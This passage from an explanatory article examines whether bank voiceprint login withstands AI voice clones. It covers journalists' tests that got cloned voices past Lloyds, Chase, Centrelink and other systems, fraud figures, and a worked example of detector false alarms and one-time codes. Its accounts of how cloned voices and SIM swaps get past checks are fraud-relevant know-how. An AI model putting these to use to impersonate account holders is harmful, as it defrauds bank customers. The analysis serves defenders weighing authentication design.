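and its rounding noise is about 38 dB below the speech. FakeBob's digital perturbations were louder than that, at about 31 dB below the speech, so rounding alone wouldn't drown them out. Older mobile codecs use about 12,000 bits per second or fewer. They describe the speech by a filter and a source, much like a vocal tract and vocal folds, and a perturbation that doesn't resemble speech may not survive. The loudspeaker experiments described earlier left out the codec, so it is unclear how often a perturbation would work on a bank's line.

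Replays and clones are much more likely to work, because a phone line has to preserve the features that make a voice recognizable. Pindrop reports that in its 2014 experiment on recorded phone calls, voice conversion fooled a verifier 6–15% of the time, compared with a normal error rate of 1.75%. Kassis and Hengartner later got altered clones past several spoofing detectors over real calls.

An attacker can keep the loudspeaker and the room from distorting a perturbation by sending it digitally from a computer, but the call then comes from an unfamiliar device and probably the wrong number. Callers can fake a number, but the network data may still look suspicious. An attacker with the victim's unlocked phone has the right number and device, but the simplest way to use them is to play the clone into the microphone, so attacks with the most convincing phone tend not to have the cleanest audio.

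### Journalists with cloned voices

Journalists began testing voice login with cloned voices six years after the BBC's test with a reporter's twin at HSBC. In February 2023 Joseph Cox of Vice uploaded about five minutes of his speech to ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning service, and called Lloyds. The bank's software rejected the cloned voice several times. After Cox adjusted the clone, he got in and could see balances and recent transactions. He also had to give his date of birth, which a fraudster can often find online.

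A month later, a reporter used an AI voice clone to test the voiceprint system of Centrelink, the Australian welfare service. Guardian Australia's *AI can fool voice recognition used to verify identity by Centrelink* reports that the clone worked. The agency responsible for Centrelink said on its website that the system included liveness detection, according to Biometric Update's *AI tools make layering technologies a requirement for voice authentication*. If the system did include liveness detection, it didn't stop this clone.

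Stern (2023), in *I Cloned Myself With AI. She Fooled My Bank and My Family*, used an AI clone of her voice to call Chase about her credit card. The automated system asked for her name and address, accepted the clone's voice and put the call through to an agent. When an intern called and imitated Stern, the system asked for further proof, which suggests the verifier was rejecting other people's voices as it should.

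Vahl's test for the BBC came closest to a physical attack. She played her cloned voice to Santander and Halifax through studio loudspeakers, and both banks accepted it. She then repeated the test at her kitchen table through an iPad's loudspeaker, and it worked again.

| Test | Service | Speech used for the clone | Attempts | Also needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vice, February 2023 | Lloyds | About 5 minutes | Several failures before success | Date of birth |
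| Guardian Australia, March 2023 | Centrelink | 4 minutes | Not reported | Customer reference number |
| Stern, April 2023 | Chase | About 90 minutes | No failures reported | Name and address |
| Vahl | Santander, Halifax | A radio interview | No failures reported | Her registered phone |

These tests can't be used to estimate a success rate. Each journalist attacked their own account with good recordings and the right personal details, and failed clones are less likely to become news stories. Vahl's registered phone also passed a check that would have hindered most strangers. She acknowledges that a criminal would need to steal the phone and keep it unlocked.

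Lloyds told Vice that it was adding countermeasures against synthetic voices, and that voice ID was more secure than asking customers for things they know. Santander and Halifax made a similar claim to the BBC about security questions. They may be right, because criminals can buy stolen personal details in bulk but have to clone voices one at a time. But asking for a date of birth offers little protection, so voice ID could be more secure than that and still be weak. Chase said that callers must provide additional information to complete transactions.

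### Demonstrations and recorded losses

Lloyds said in 2023 that it hadn't seen a synthetic voice used to defraud its customers, and that voice ID had greatly reduced fraud in telephone banking. Santander later told the BBC that it had seen no fraud resulting from voice ID. Both banks have an interest in presenting voice ID as secure. They might also record a successful attack with a cloned voice as an ordinary account takeover, since the login would look genuine.

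Still, there seems to be no well-documented public case in which a voice clone passed a bank's voiceprint check and a customer lost money. Lists of incidents don't settle the matter, because they can include tests in which nobody stole anything. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards, for instance, has an entry on Stern's test, *AI Deepfake Clone Successfully Bypasses Bank Security and Deceives Family* (2023).

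Most of the large published fraud figures cover far more than voice login. American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* quotes a Deloitte projection that American losses from fraud using generative AI will rise from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027. In American Banker's 2025 survey of 125 executives in banking, credit unions and payments, a third reported deepfake attacks, but the published result doesn't show how many of those attacks targeted voiceprints.

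Many criminals can bypass voice verification by deceiving a person. A criminal might clone a customer's voice to persuade an adviser who knows it to make a transfer, or pose as the bank and ask the customer to move the money. In *Testimony of Paul Benda*, Benda (2026) told the US Senate on behalf of the American Bankers Association that 14 large banks had identified an average of 26,196 such bank-impersonation scams each in 2025, up 150% from 2024. Even a perfect spoofing detector on the bank's phone line would stop none of these scams, because the criminal calls the customer.

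### Altman's warning

*AI's voice mimicking software is so powerful that Sam Altman is terrified* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told regulators and bankers at the US Federal Reserve in July 2025 that it was "crazy" for institutions to let people move large sums with a voiceprint. "AI has fully defeated that," he said. OpenAI had advised businesses in 2024 to phase out voice-based authentication while it prepared its own voice-cloning tool. Altman also has an interest in what replaces voice authentication, and Biometric Update pointed to World, his identity venture.

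Altman's phrase "fully defeated" goes further than the public evidence. Cox's clone failed several times, and the best detectors in the ASVspoof 5 contest caught most of the clones they were tested on. But an attacker can choose the cloning software that works best, and several of those detectors did much worse on unfamiliar recordings. Altman's narrower claim, that a voiceprint alone shouldn't authorize a large transfer, is hard to dispute.

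The industry hardly disputed it. Pindrop replied that he was right, but blamed reliance on any single factor. It said banks should first check whether the caller is a real human, and only then whether they are the right person. Jim Mortensen, an adviser at the research firm Datos Insights, told American Banker that banks were combining voice with a PIN or a security question, along with deepfake detection. A year later, Benda told senators that no single "deepfake detector" could solve the problem and that banks needed several independent signals.

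This reply is valid, but it implies that the voice matters much less than the old slogan about passwords suggested. If a PIN or a registered device stops the attacker, the bank could ask what the voiceprint adds. It may save genuine customers time, and it still stops a stranger who has stolen a PIN but can't clone the voice.

### 100,000 calls and 20 clones

Suppose a call centre receives 100,000 calls a day, of which 20 are clones that fool the verifier. Its detector wrongly flags 5% of genuine callers and misses 10% of clones (invented figures, like the others in this example). Each day it flags

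genuine callers: 99,980 × 0.05 = 4,999

clones: 20 × 0.90 = 18

Only one alarm in 279 is real. If each extra check takes a minute, genuine callers spend a total of 83 hours a day on them. For half the alarms to be real while the detector still catches 18 clones, its false alarm rate would need to be about 0.018%, or one genuine caller in 5,500.

Pindrop says its detector catches 93.2% of speech from voice generators that are new to it. That would be 18 or 19 of the 20 clones. The company doesn't give a false alarm rate with that figure, though, and that rate determines almost all of the work of checking flagged calls.

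Checking the caller's number can reduce false alarms. Suppose 90% of the clones but only 20% of genuine calls come from an unregistered number. The R for an unregistered number is 0.90 / 0.20 = 4.5. If the bank investigates only calls that fail both checks, it flags about 1,000 genuine callers instead of 5,000, and about one alarm in 63 is real. However, it catches 16 clones a day instead of 18.

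A second factor changes the result more. Say the bank sends a one-time code, which 98% of genuine callers and 5% of attackers can supply. The bank can ask for the code when the detector raises an alarm, when a caller wants to move money, or in both cases. The table assumes that 5% of genuine callers and all 20 attackers want to move money.

| Who has to give a code | Genuine callers who fail | Clones that reach account information | Clones that move money |
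|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Callers the detector flags | 100 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Callers who want to move money | 100 | 20 | 1 |
| Both groups | 195 | 2.9 | 1 |

Requiring a code for every transfer protects money better than requiring one only from callers the detector flags as suspicious. It inconveniences no more people and doesn't require a detector. The detector is useful for protecting account information, which callers can otherwise get without a code.

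The 5% figure depends on the code being independent of the rest of the attack. A cloned voice doesn't help an attacker read a customer's text messages, but a thief who calls from the customer's unlocked phone, as Vahl imagined, will receive the code on that phone. A SIM swap also sends the code to the attacker. Benda also warns that criminals posing as the bank ask customers to read out their codes. A PIN that the customer never keeps on the phone would be a better second factor against a phone thief, though not against a caller who persuades the customer to reveal it.

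### Who still uses voice login

Some banks and government agencies still offer voice login despite the warnings. Lloyds Bank was still offering Voice ID in February 2026, and Bank of Scotland, part of the same group, was offering it in July 2026. The Australian Taxation Office (2026) published a privacy notice in January covering callers who enrol or verify a voiceprint. It also offers voice authentication in its app, according to Australian Government Architecture's *Australian Taxation Office voice authentication solution*. In the United States, by contrast, NIST's guidelines now rule out voice comparison for federal services.

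Metro Credit Union in Massachusetts, which has nearly 200,000 members, chose a voice authentication system in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop*.

The largest technology companies have been moving the other way. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, closed Voice ID, its service for call centres, to new customers on 20 May 2025 and set 20 May 2026 as the end of support. AWS's *Amazon Connect Monthly Newsletter* (2025) gives no reason beyond "careful consideration". It recommends Pindrop's product or one-time codes by text message. (This is a separate product from the Alexa feature of the same name.)

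Microsoft had a similar service for developers, called Speaker Recognition. A volunteer moderator answering a user's question on Microsoft's help site (Karyna, 2025) wrote that the company had announced it would retire the service on 30 September 2025, but gave no reason. Google removed its Speaker ID service from its website in July 2025, according to CX Today.

Nuance's Gatekeeper matters more to banks. Microsoft bought Nuance in 2022, when Nuance had 80–90% of the call-centre market. FinTech Futures' *Lloyds Banking Group launches voice ID for telephone banking* names Nuance as the original supplier of Voice ID at Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland. In August 2025 the consultant Matt Smallman told CX Today that Gatekeeper had officially been off sale for a year, but that customers were still buying it and it had no end date. Resemble AI's *The Gen AI First Alternative to Nuance Gatekeeper*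 has since listed end dates of December 2025 for the hosted version and June 2026 for the version customers run themselves. Resemble AI sells a replacement, so banks should confirm those dates with Microsoft.

Fear of voice clones only partly explains these exits. Smallman argues that AWS and Google sold cheap products without the customization and fraud watchlists that large banks need, and that better synthetic speech then raised the risk to the companies' reputations. Simon Marchand, another consultant, told Biometric Update that Amazon had invested too little and lacked the expertise. Neither consultant was involved in the companies' decisions, but both accounts are consistent with the market being small and never central to the companies' business.

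Businesses that change supplier may have to enrol every customer again. AWS says that callers moving from Voice ID to Pindrop must do so because their enrolments can't be transferred, although Biometric Update reported that they could. AWS's account is more plausible for the voiceprints themselves, since vectors from different networks aren't comparable. A business that kept the original recordings, and had permission to reuse them, could compute new voiceprints without contacting customers.
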